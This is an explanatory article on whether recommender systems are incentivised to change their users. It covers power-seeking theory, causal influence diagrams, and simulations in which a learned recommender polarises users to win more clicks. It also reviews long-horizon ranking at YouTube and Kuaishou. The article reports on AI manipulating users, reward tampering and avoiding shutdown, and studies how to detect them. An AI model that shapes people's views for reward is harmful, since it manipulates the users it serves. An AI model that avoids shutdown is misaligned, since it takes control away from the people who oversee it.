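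*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, examines the thesis using a superintelligent agent with random desires. Every way the world could turn out is given a random value, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a single choice between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The same is true in the four-state example, where music is worth more than departure in half of all draws. But keeping the user is best in three quarters of draws, because three of the four states keep the user. Even odds between each pair of options are therefore compatible with a strong tendency towards a group of options.

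Gallow does find that agents with random desires lean towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve their present desires and acts that allow more choices later. To illustrate the first tendency, one slate might be certain to produce one outcome, while another could produce any of four outcomes with equal probability. The uncertain slate's expected value is the average of four random values. Under Gallow's assumptions, it varies half as much from one set of desires to another, so the uncertain slate is less often the best choice available, and also less often the worst. He finds no general tendency towards survival, gaining resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement, though these may come with having more choices in a particular situation.

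Gallow calls a decision small-world if different acts can lead to the same outcome, as when many slates could turn a user into a music fan. He calls it grand-world if the outcome includes which act the agent chose, as a log of the slates shown does. Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions, because they may care about what they do as well as about the results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. Which description fits a ranker depends on how it is rewarded. If it is rewarded for watch time and the content of the slates makes no other difference, the small-world description includes everything that matters to its objective.

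Some criticisms concern the inference from keeping options open to taking power from people. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that POWER is the ability to achieve goals of any kind, including helping humanity. A ranker rewarded for its users' long-term satisfaction likewise has more POWER while they are present, but this doesn't show that it is harming them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results have limited predictive value, but expects them to predict more when agents have a chance of near-absolute power, which no present ranker has.

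Other criticisms matter less for feeds. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would probably understand why disempowering humanity is wrong, and that language models already reproduce many human moral judgements. A system that predicts clicks has no such understanding, so its objective and training have to limit its behaviour.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The POWER theorems describe optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. A real ranker observes its users' interests only partly, and nobody has computed an optimal policy for a billion people. If power-seeking tendencies appeared only in perfect optimisers, they would have little relevance to real feeds.

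*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality isn't necessary. It considers any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable settings, such as a reward function or an arbitrary number. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. If n such rearrangements all give different settings, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the four-state example, n is 3, because departure can swap rewards with each of the three live states.

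The procedure doesn't have to optimise anything for the theorem to apply. In one example, it reads a number from 1 to 6, sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is 1, and keeps him alive otherwise, so five of its six settings keep him alive. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

Whether a training method is retargetable depends partly on how well it explores. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple for keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't affect what it learns. A method that explores three more rooms can find a sword. If the sword is worth less than the key in the first room, the method may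 learn to stay there, but swapping the two rewards makes it learn to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and so more prone to power-seeking.

They also distinguish procedures that people can retarget over actions from those that people can retarget over final outcomes, and they consider the first kind less worrying. Rankers are plainly retargetable over actions, since changing the weight on replies can move a provocative post to the top of the slate. But the four-state example requires a ranker that engineers can retarget over its users' states. A supervised ranker that learns from each day's clicks has no setting that an engineer could change to make it aim for more music fans next year. The engineer could push music up the slate by hand, but then the engineer would be doing the planning, not the ranker. A reinforcement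 learner that is rewarded for later states does have such a setting, but changing it would work only if the learner's exploration included slates that turn other users into music fans.

Even then, the reward function may not describe what the trained system does. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will keep pursuing reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address part of this problem. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when the agent can choose whether to shut down in a new situation, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

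How widely such a result applies depends on which rewards training leaves undetermined. Suppose training has fixed the rewards for politics, sport and music at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but has never included a user leaving, so the learned reward for departure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Letting the user leave is then best under 30 per cent of the goals compatible with training, those that reward departure above 0.7. If training has also fixed the reward for departure at 0, letting the user leave is best under none of them. A platform's logs contain many users who stopped coming back, but a ranker learns from these absences only if its training connects them with the slates those users saw beforehand.

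## When a ranker has an incentive to influence its users

We can check whether a ranker's objective rewards influencing its users by drawing a diagram of what a slate affects and looking for a path from the slate, through the user, to the reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects around a decision. It has three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes are what the system chooses, such as a slate.
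- Utility nodes are the quantities that count as reward, such as clicks.
- Structural nodes are all the other variables, such as a user's interests.

An arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Arrows into a decision node instead show what information the system has when it chooses. Arrows can't form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment. A full model also specifies how each variable depends on chance and on the variables with arrows into it.

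Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable X if its decision can affect its reward by way of X. The exact definition relies on a thought experiment, in which the system keeps its best decision but X takes the value it would have had after some other decision, a. The incentive exists if, for some a and every optimal policy,

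E[U with Xₐ] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward and Xₐ is the value of X after decision a. Both averages are conditional on what the system knows when it chooses.

Suppose a user visits a feed twice and sees one post each time. The user has a 0.4 chance of clicking on a music post and a 0.3 chance of clicking on a politics post. Seeing a politics post on the first visit raises the chance of a click on politics to 0.6 on the second, while seeing a music post changes nothing. On the second visit, the ranker shows whichever topic the user is more likely to click on. Opening with music gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 expected clicks, and opening with politics gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the ranker does better to open with politics. If it opened with politics but the user's interests were those a music post would have left, the expected clicks would fall to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Because this differs from 0.9,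 the ranker has an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real feed, but the diagram alone is enough to answer part of the question. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive, so if there is no such path, no numbers can produce it.

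An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its decisions affect the variable and the variable affects its objective. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather. His decisions have no effect on the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. A side effect meets the first condition but not the second. If a feed kept people up late and their tiredness had no effect on later clicks, the ranker would have no incentive to influence their sleep, however much the lost sleep harmed them.

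### The diagram of a feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans build a diagram of this kind for a media feed, starting with only the quantities that the platform records. The state S₀ summarises the user's past clicks, and the system takes it as input when choosing the slate A₀. S₀ and A₀ both affect the new state S₁, and the reward R₀ comes from comparing the two states to see whether the user clicked. In this diagram, the slate affects the reward only through the click record. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this influence as desirable, since the ranker's job is to find posts that users will click on.

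They then add the user's hidden interests, θ, which distinguish readers like Alice and Bob whose click records are the same. Interests affect the clicks recorded on each visit. The slate may in turn affect the interests that the user brings to the next visit. Together these arrows create a second route to reward:

slate A₀ → interests θ₁ → clicks S₂ → reward R₁.

This path leads from a decision node through the user's interests to a utility node, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on those interests. Longer paths pass through the user's interests at many successive visits before reaching a reward.

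Removing any arrow from a path breaks the path. The arrow from interests to clicks has to stay, because a feed would be useless if interests had no effect on clicks. The arrow from slates to interests is less certain. Kasirzadeh and Evans include it because it is plausible that what people read changes what interests them, but they offer no model of how. The last arrow matters only if R₁ counts in the objective. If only R₀ counts, the path through θ₁ cannot affect the objective, because these interests form after the first visit's clicks.

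Passing the test is necessary for the incentive but does not establish that a ranker will act on it. In the two-visit example, suppose that a politics post raises the later chance of a politics click only to 0.45. Opening with politics now gives 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 expected clicks, less than the 0.8 from opening with music, so the best ranker opens with music and leaves the user's interests unchanged. The incentive still exists under the formal definition, because a ranker that could show the music post and also get the interests that a politics post produces would expect 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85 clicks. The diagram is the same in both cases, and only the click probabilities determine whether changing the user's interests gains more clicks than it loses.

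The definition requires only that the two averages differ, so it also counts influence that would lower the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a recommender has an instrumental goal only if the particular change in interests also increases the expected reward.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Even if changing users would increase reward, a ranker has to learn to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use separate words for the opportunity, what the training method can pick up, and what the learner does:

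- An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's outputs cause in its future inputs. A feed can cause one by changing who visits or what existing visitors click on. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive away the unpredictable ones, because doing so could improve the score. A myopic learner doesn't observe how its recommendations affect who comes back, so this incentive stays hidden from it.

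Population-based training can reveal the incentive without any change to the performance measure. It trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to drive away unpredictable users scores better by the next comparison, so the procedure copies it. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of selection could change behaviour completely. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, because it may be too hard to work out which posts drive people away, or some other way of improving the score may be more effective.

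These terms match the links in the chain from slate to X to later reward to training or selection. An incentive is present when changing X through the slate increases later reward, and revealed when training or selection counts that reward. Whether the ranker pursues it depends on its ability to find the right slates. A ranker that never tries to change its users is hard to interpret because the incentive may be absent or hidden, or the ranker may have had too little training to find a successful strategy.

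A ranker may still influence its users by accident when its incentive to do so is hidden from it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a simulated feed in which users became more interested in whatever topic they saw. Some preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random. An accurate recommender caused faster drift because it showed the same topics more often. A change in users' tastes is therefore weak evidence that a ranker had an incentive to produce it.

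### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender engages in "user tampering" when it changes a user's opinions to get more reward later. They define this behaviour separately from the opportunity for it, which exists when user tampering is "learnable". This means the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at one or more points in time. Whether user tampering counts as manipulation is another, ethical question.

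A recommender exploits user tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later interests. In the original two-visit example, a ranker that maximises total clicks opens with politics. If seeing politics had no effect on interests, that opening would give only 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 clicks, so the same learning process would produce a ranker that opens with music. Because the two openings differ, the first ranker exploits user tampering.

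This comparison is useful, but it also flags some harmless systems. Suppose a myopic ranker in the same example shows music first but sometimes tries politics during training. After a politics post, the user has a 0.6 chance of clicking on more politics, so the ranker shows politics again. In the counterfactual world, the chance would still be 0.3, and the ranker would switch to music. Its policies differ between the two worlds, although it is only responding to a change in interests that it caused by accident. A recommendation that gives up clicks now and gains them later only through its effect on the user would be better evidence of tampering.

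Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from reward-function tampering, in which an agent changes the rule that turns outcomes into reward. A cleaning robot would do this if it altered its own program to count a dirty floor as clean. In their model of a feed, a user's responses determine which recommendations earn reward, but the reward rule is explicit and never changes, and a click earns 1 both before and after the user's interests shift. Interests affect the chance of a click, which is part of the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering".

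The difference matters because several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden quantity an agent might alter has no effect on the next state. In a feed, this quantity is the user's interests, which affect the next state because they influence the clicks it records. Removing every trace of past clicks from the state would satisfy the assumption, but the system could no longer learn which recommendations work for which users.

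### A simulated political feed

To see whether a standard learning method would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it chooses a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start. The five types of user begin with these chances of clicking:

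| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarising effect into the simulation. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users, but centrists are unaffected. The effect is a simplified version of a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The researchers capped click probabilities at 0.75 so that polarised users would not click on everything from their own side.

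The recommender cannot see a user's type or click probabilities. Its state consists of six numbers: how many posts from each source the user has seen and how many of them the user has clicked on. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. After each recommendation it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

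where r is the reward, s′ the new state, max takes the best next action a′, and α a small step size. The value of later clicks gradually works its way back to the recommendations that came before them. The six counts allow just under two million states, few enough for a table. Large feeds need neural networks instead, but Kasirzadeh and Evans preferred the table because, given enough experience, this method provably approaches the best policy. With a neural network, a failure to tamper might only have meant that the network missed the better strategy.

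Each training episode used one of the five users at random. The researchers then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, it followed a pattern with three overlapping phases:

1. Profile: mostly during the first quarter, it recommended left-wing and centrist posts, and the clicks indicated what kind of user it was serving.
2. Polarise: mostly during the second quarter, it recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them.
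3. Satisfy: during the second half, it recommended mainly left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on.

The policy did the reverse with right-wing users. It largely followed the initial preferences of centrists, who could not become polarised. Comparison with the centrists shows that the policy gave up immediate clicks only with users whose preferences it could change for later gain.

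The timing of the phases follows from the rewards. Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies a strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts raise that chance from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. If the recommender then shows 23 left-wing posts, it can expect 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing 30 left-wing posts. Showing a single right-wing post at the start gives up 0.3 expected clicks and adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on each later left-wing post. It therefore increases total expected clicks only if at least eight left-wing posts follow, so the recommender has no reason to polarise users late in the episode.

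Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested the policy on four types of user that had not appeared in training, two with more extreme preferences and two who rarely clicked on centrist posts. The same phases appeared with all four, so the policy had learned to respond to patterns of clicks and wasn't limited to the five original users. This transfer is modest, because the new users became polarised in the same way and the table already covered every combination of counts they could produce.

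The simulation is good evidence that user tampering can emerge from a reward for clicks alone, but weak evidence about real platforms. Nobody programmed the recommender to polarise users, yet it learned a strategy that gave up clicks to do so. However, the researchers had built the effect it exploited into the simulation, and had removed most of the obstacles a real ranker faces, such as thousands of topics and users whose interests change for other reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is far simpler than an industrial feed, and suggest repeating the experiment with neural networks, longer episodes and more realistic users.

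Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommended at random for the first ten rounds, then kept recommending the source that had earned the most clicks per post. The baseline earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because repeated training still led to the polarising policy when other policies would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by giving up deliberate polarisation. But the baseline benefited from some accidental polarisation. Its ten random recommendations would include about three posts from the opposing side on average, so a recommender that never showed opposing posts might have done worse.

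In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this simulation, Sparr (2022) deliberately gave recommenders rewards that encouraged them to influence users. Influence was therefore part of what the designer asked for, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation it was only a means to clicks. Sparr presents the thesis as a warning about possible future uses and doesn't claim that such tampering is already happening.

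### Planning, habit and selection

The simulated recommender's behaviour was closer to a learned habit than to a plan. Its table held estimated values for three sources in each state, and right-wing posts had high values in certain states because they had tended to come before many clicks in training. A planning ranker would search a model of how slates change people for a sequence that leads to more clicks. The simulated recommender had no such model, and none of its table entries described an opinion or predicted how one would change. People often say that a ranker "wants" to change its users, which suggests a plan that this recommender did not have.

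Selection among models can produce the same behaviour even if no single model learns from long-term results. When engineers keep whichever ranker brings the most return visits, they may pick one that happens to make users' interests easier to serve. That ranker may have learned only to predict today's clicks, and the engineers may not know why it did best.

These mechanisms would respond differently if opposing posts stopped polarising people. A planner with an updated model would stop using the posts immediately. The Q-learning table would keep recommending them until further training lowered their values, and a ranker chosen by the engineers might continue until the engineers ran another comparison. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, the Q-learning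 table is an agent only when considered together with its training process.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be at least as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. In the first version of the two-visit example, the ranker opens with politics. If a music post were guaranteed to leave the user with the same new interests, opening with music would earn 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 expected click instead of 0.9. Changing the user's interests was therefore the ranker's reason for opening with politics, so by this definition the ranker intended the change.

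In the version where politics raises the chance of a later click only to 0.45, the ranker opens with music to get the immediate click. It does not intend any effect on the user's interests, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on them. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, so a diagram alone cannot show whether a ranker with the incentive also has the intention.

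Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, for when nobody can inspect what a system represents internally. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. For a feed, this could mean simulating users who become more partisan whatever they see, and checking whether the recommender still chooses opposing posts. They acknowledge that the behavioural version attributes intentions to a very broad range of systems and suits those that behave most like rational agents. The result also depends on whether the recommender can keep learning during the test, because one that follows a fixed table could not respond to the change.

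A commenter in *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a forum discussion of Russell's warning about recommenders, proposes a similar experiment that avoids the word "intention". The commenter asks whether training would still select a model that showed so much extreme political content if that content did not make users' views more predictable, and guesses that it would, because such content also attracts clicks in the short term. If so, a feed could make its users more extreme even if their later predictability played no part in why it showed them that content.

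## How the optimisation horizon changes the incentive

Changing a user usually reduces a ranker's reward now and increases it later. Whether the change produces a net gain therefore depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future engineers count the consequences of a slate when they train a ranker or choose between versions of it.

### When shaping a user pays

Suppose a user clicks on item A with probability 0.4 and on item B with probability 0.1, and that showing B once permanently raises the probability of a click on A to 0.6. The table gives the expected clicks from two policies.

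| Steps | Always show A | Show B once, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Shaping the user by opening with B yields fewer total clicks than always showing A over one or two steps, but more over three or more. If the steps continue forever with discount factor γ, always showing A is worth 0.4/(1 − γ), and opening with B is worth 0.1 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ). Opening with B is worth more when γ exceeds 0.6.

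In general, if shaping loses c clicks now and adds g clicks to every later step, it increases the discounted total when γ > c/(c + g). A long horizon therefore makes even weak influence worthwhile. At γ = 0.95, a permanent rise of about 0.016 in the chance of a click makes up for the 0.3 clicks lost by showing B. If the user has a 10 per cent chance of leaving for good after each step, the later gains are less likely to arrive, and the threshold for γ in the original example rises from 0.6 to about 0.67.

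How much time a discount factor γ covers depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.95 covers roughly an evening's viewing if each step is a slate, but can cover weeks if each step is a session.

A myopic ranker, with γ = 0, compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows A. It may still shape the user by accident, for example by showing B at random to collect data or by overestimating how many people will click on B. But its objective gives B no credit for the extra clicks on A, so those clicks give it no incentive to show B again. Setting γ to 0 therefore looks like a simple way to prevent deliberate influence.

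### Two tests of myopia

Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic training keeps learners from pursuing later gains. They built two environments so simple that any learner with a revealed incentive should be able to pursue it. In each, the learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes the test if it ignores the chance.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now, so this strategy lowers the total error over the two steps whenever it reduces the next step's error by more than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this deliberately bad prediction.

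The other test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is the better policy when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5, but a learner with γ = 0 should defect. Such a learner therefore passes the test by defecting, because cooperating would mean that it was giving up immediate reward for later reward, which a myopic learner should not do.

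Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside an outer loop, a slower process that compares learners and adjusts or replaces them. They used population-based training, with copying at regular intervals. Many learners now failed, although each was still myopic and the outer loop scored them only by their loss or reward on the last step of each interval. Failures were more common with large populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner by chance. They were also more common with short intervals, which gave the outer loop more opportunities to copy such a learner.

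An outer loop can reward foresight because it measures results over a longer period than the learner does. At the final step of an interval, a learner that has cooperated throughout still benefits from having cooperated on the previous step. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one step.

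Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared the learners after every step. The researchers suggest that the method was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to earn more. Suppose five learners are cooperating and earning 0, and one switches to defection. It earns 0.5 and the outer loop copies it. Two rounds later, both defectors are earning −0.5, less than the cooperators, so the outer loop begins to replace them.

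The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with γ = 0, so each action's estimated value was its average past reward. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that usually cooperates earns 0.5 when it first defects and −0.5 for each further defection in a row, so its estimate for defection soon falls and it goes back to cooperating. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed this way, and in longer runs the behaviour persisted over 50,000 steps.

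The Q-learning result is more fragile than the others. It required the learner to start with an invented memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always came to defect. The result still shows that setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour when a learner has no information about how its earlier actions affected its present reward. A ranker whose inputs leave out a user's past slates could make a similar mistake by crediting today's slate with clicks that earlier slates made more likely.

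### Drift in a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Their interest in its topic rises whether or not they wanted to see it.

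The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both conditions. The outer loop of population-based training copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy in predicting clicks improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Learners with the outer loop caused more drift than those without it when their accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

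The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can increase an existing drift. This result held only when users began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than people's interests. The experiment cannot show that real feeds change people, because the simulation already had the drift built in.

Context swapping is meant to remove the incentive by moving learners between parallel copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices reward to improve its surroundings then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so the outer loop is less likely to favour it. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with ten learners and the shortest interval.

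In the news feed, context swapping did not significantly reduce the drift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the feed diverge, so a learner adapted to one type of audience may suddenly have to serve another. In the unit tests, by contrast, every copy needed the same behaviour.

### Outer loops on real platforms

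An A/B test can act as an outer loop when it compares rankers on what users do over days or weeks. Suppose two myopic rankers serve the user in the break-even example. One predicts clicks correctly and always shows A. The other overestimates clicks on B for new users, so it shows B once before correcting itself. The accurate ranker wins a one-visit test by 0.4 clicks to 0.1, but the inaccurate one wins a ten-visit test by 5.5 to 4.0, so engineers who choose by total clicks over ten visits will keep it.

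The inaccurate ranker wins the longer test only because each user stays with the same version. If the platform randomly reassigned users at every visit, both versions would benefit from the increased interest in A, much as in context swapping. But this test would also miss improvements that take time to appear, such as users returning because they trust the recommendations. It would therefore be a poor guide to retention, the share of users who come back, which many platforms most want to raise.

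Automated searches for the weights in a ranking formula can do the same job as A/B tests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues report in *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou use formulas to combine predictions of user behaviour, and tune the weights by such searches. One common method tries many sets of weights, keeps those that score best and tries new sets near them. If the score is the share of users who return the next day, the search optimises for an outcome a day away, even when every underlying model predicts only immediate responses. However, a handful of weights can encode only a simple strategy. They might favour videos that lead people to follow a creator, but they could not encode the profile, polarise and satisfy sequence from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Population-based training copies whole networks, so it can select from a far wider range of strategies.

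Engineers also choose the rewards and metrics, and YouTube has automated part of this work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents built on Google's Gemini language models that rewrite parts of the ranker on YouTube's video watch page. They write the problem as two nested optimisations:

θ\*(Φ) = arg min L(θ, Φ), Φ\* = arg max M(θ\*(Φ)).

Here Φ is the configuration, including the network's design, the training algorithm and the definition of reward. The inner optimisation finds the model weights θ that minimise the training loss L. The outer optimisation looks for the configuration whose trained ranker does best on M, the business metrics YouTube measures in live use, subject to limits such as training cost. The ranker learns from a reward based on single sessions, but M may take days or weeks to measure, so the outer optimisation has the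 longer horizon.

One agent proposes configurations and scores them on logged data. Another chooses which of them to try on real users, reads the results and decides which experiments to stop. Human engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The agents ​found a new reward by working through user logs. It accounts for whether a user is actively engaging with the site, and it raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17 per cent. In another case, the agents adjusted four settings of the reward using only live results. Within two weeks they found a combination that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do over several months.

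This is close to the structure that caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests, and the system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run about one to ten. But it trains each new configuration on logged data instead of copying the weights of a ranker that has done well, so an accidental strategy survives only if the configuration tends to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether users' interests changed, and nothing they report indicates that the new rewards worked by changing those interests.

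Several other groups are building similar systems. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three besides Google's, and warns that agents left free to choose what to try next waste many resource-intensive trials. In *DualEvolve*, Gao, Mou and colleagues (2026) add a further loop that rewrites the agents' working rules, but they tested it on fixed collections of film ratings and Amazon reviews. A recommender cannot change users who are only old records, so such a test cannot reveal an incentive to change them.

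### How far training horizons have lengthened

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) described most practical recommenders, including YouTube's existing system, as myopic. By then, YouTube was experimenting with longer horizons. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained a model that picks candidates from millions of videos, aiming to increase users' long-term satisfaction. The training method credits each recommendation with the discounted rewards that follow it.

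The logged rewards came from the choices of earlier recommenders, which differ from those the new policy would make. Chen and colleagues therefore weighted each logged recommendation by the ratio of the new policy's probability of making it to the old policy's. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios for all later recommendations, but the product can become extremely large or small, so they left those ratios out. The model therefore learns what rewards follow a video when the old recommenders choose what comes next, which makes it harder to discover a long strategy that no earlier system followed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several later recommendations and optimises over a whole session.

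The 2019 paper introduced SlateQ, a method that estimates the long-term value of a slate from the values of its items. Its simulated users had limited time, which good items used up more slowly, and their interests tended to shift towards what they consumed. A myopic recommender increased total engagement by 4.5 per cent over random recommendations, and the best long-term version increased it by 9.7 per cent. The long-term version also recommended items of much higher quality. Its gain came partly from keeping sessions going, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing users' interests. But the simulation rewarded steering people towards better topics, and a longer horizon can favour doing this as readily as it can favour polarising them.

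In a three-week live test on YouTube's home page, SlateQ's long-term version produced significantly more engagement per session than the myopic production model. This version discounted reward by the time between visits instead of the number of visits, so returning after a week counted for less than returning the next day.

Kuaishou went further by training directly on how soon people return. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a policy that sets eight weights for each request. The weights combine predictions such as watch time and likes, and the six videos with the highest scores go to the user. The policy aims to minimise

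T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where Tᵢ is the time between the end of session i and the start of the next. It also gets credit for immediate watch time and interactions. The engineers chose γ = 0.95 because it worked better than other values. Since γ applies once per session, with no discounting within a session, the total weight is equivalent to about 20 full sessions.

Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of the horizon in a simulator built from Kuaishou data. With a basic version of their method, raising the discount factor γ from 0 to 0.9 cut the average time to return from 2.001 to 1.961 days and raised next-day retention from 59.6 to 60.1 per cent. Even with γ = 0, the method counted the wait until the next session, so the comparison is between optimising for one future visit and optimising for many. In the live test, the advantage over the previous weight search grew for about 100 days.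 Cai and colleagues attribute this growth to continued training, but the test does not rule out changes in the users as a cause.

YouTube replaced its weight search with the learned ranking function that Wu and colleagues describe. For each video, the function estimates how much more future satisfaction to expect if the user clicks than if they abandon the page. It allows for people who abandon one page and later return through another. YouTube introduced it on the watch page, then on the home and Shorts pages. The function trains on the past few days of user histories, which don't directly record effects that appear months later.

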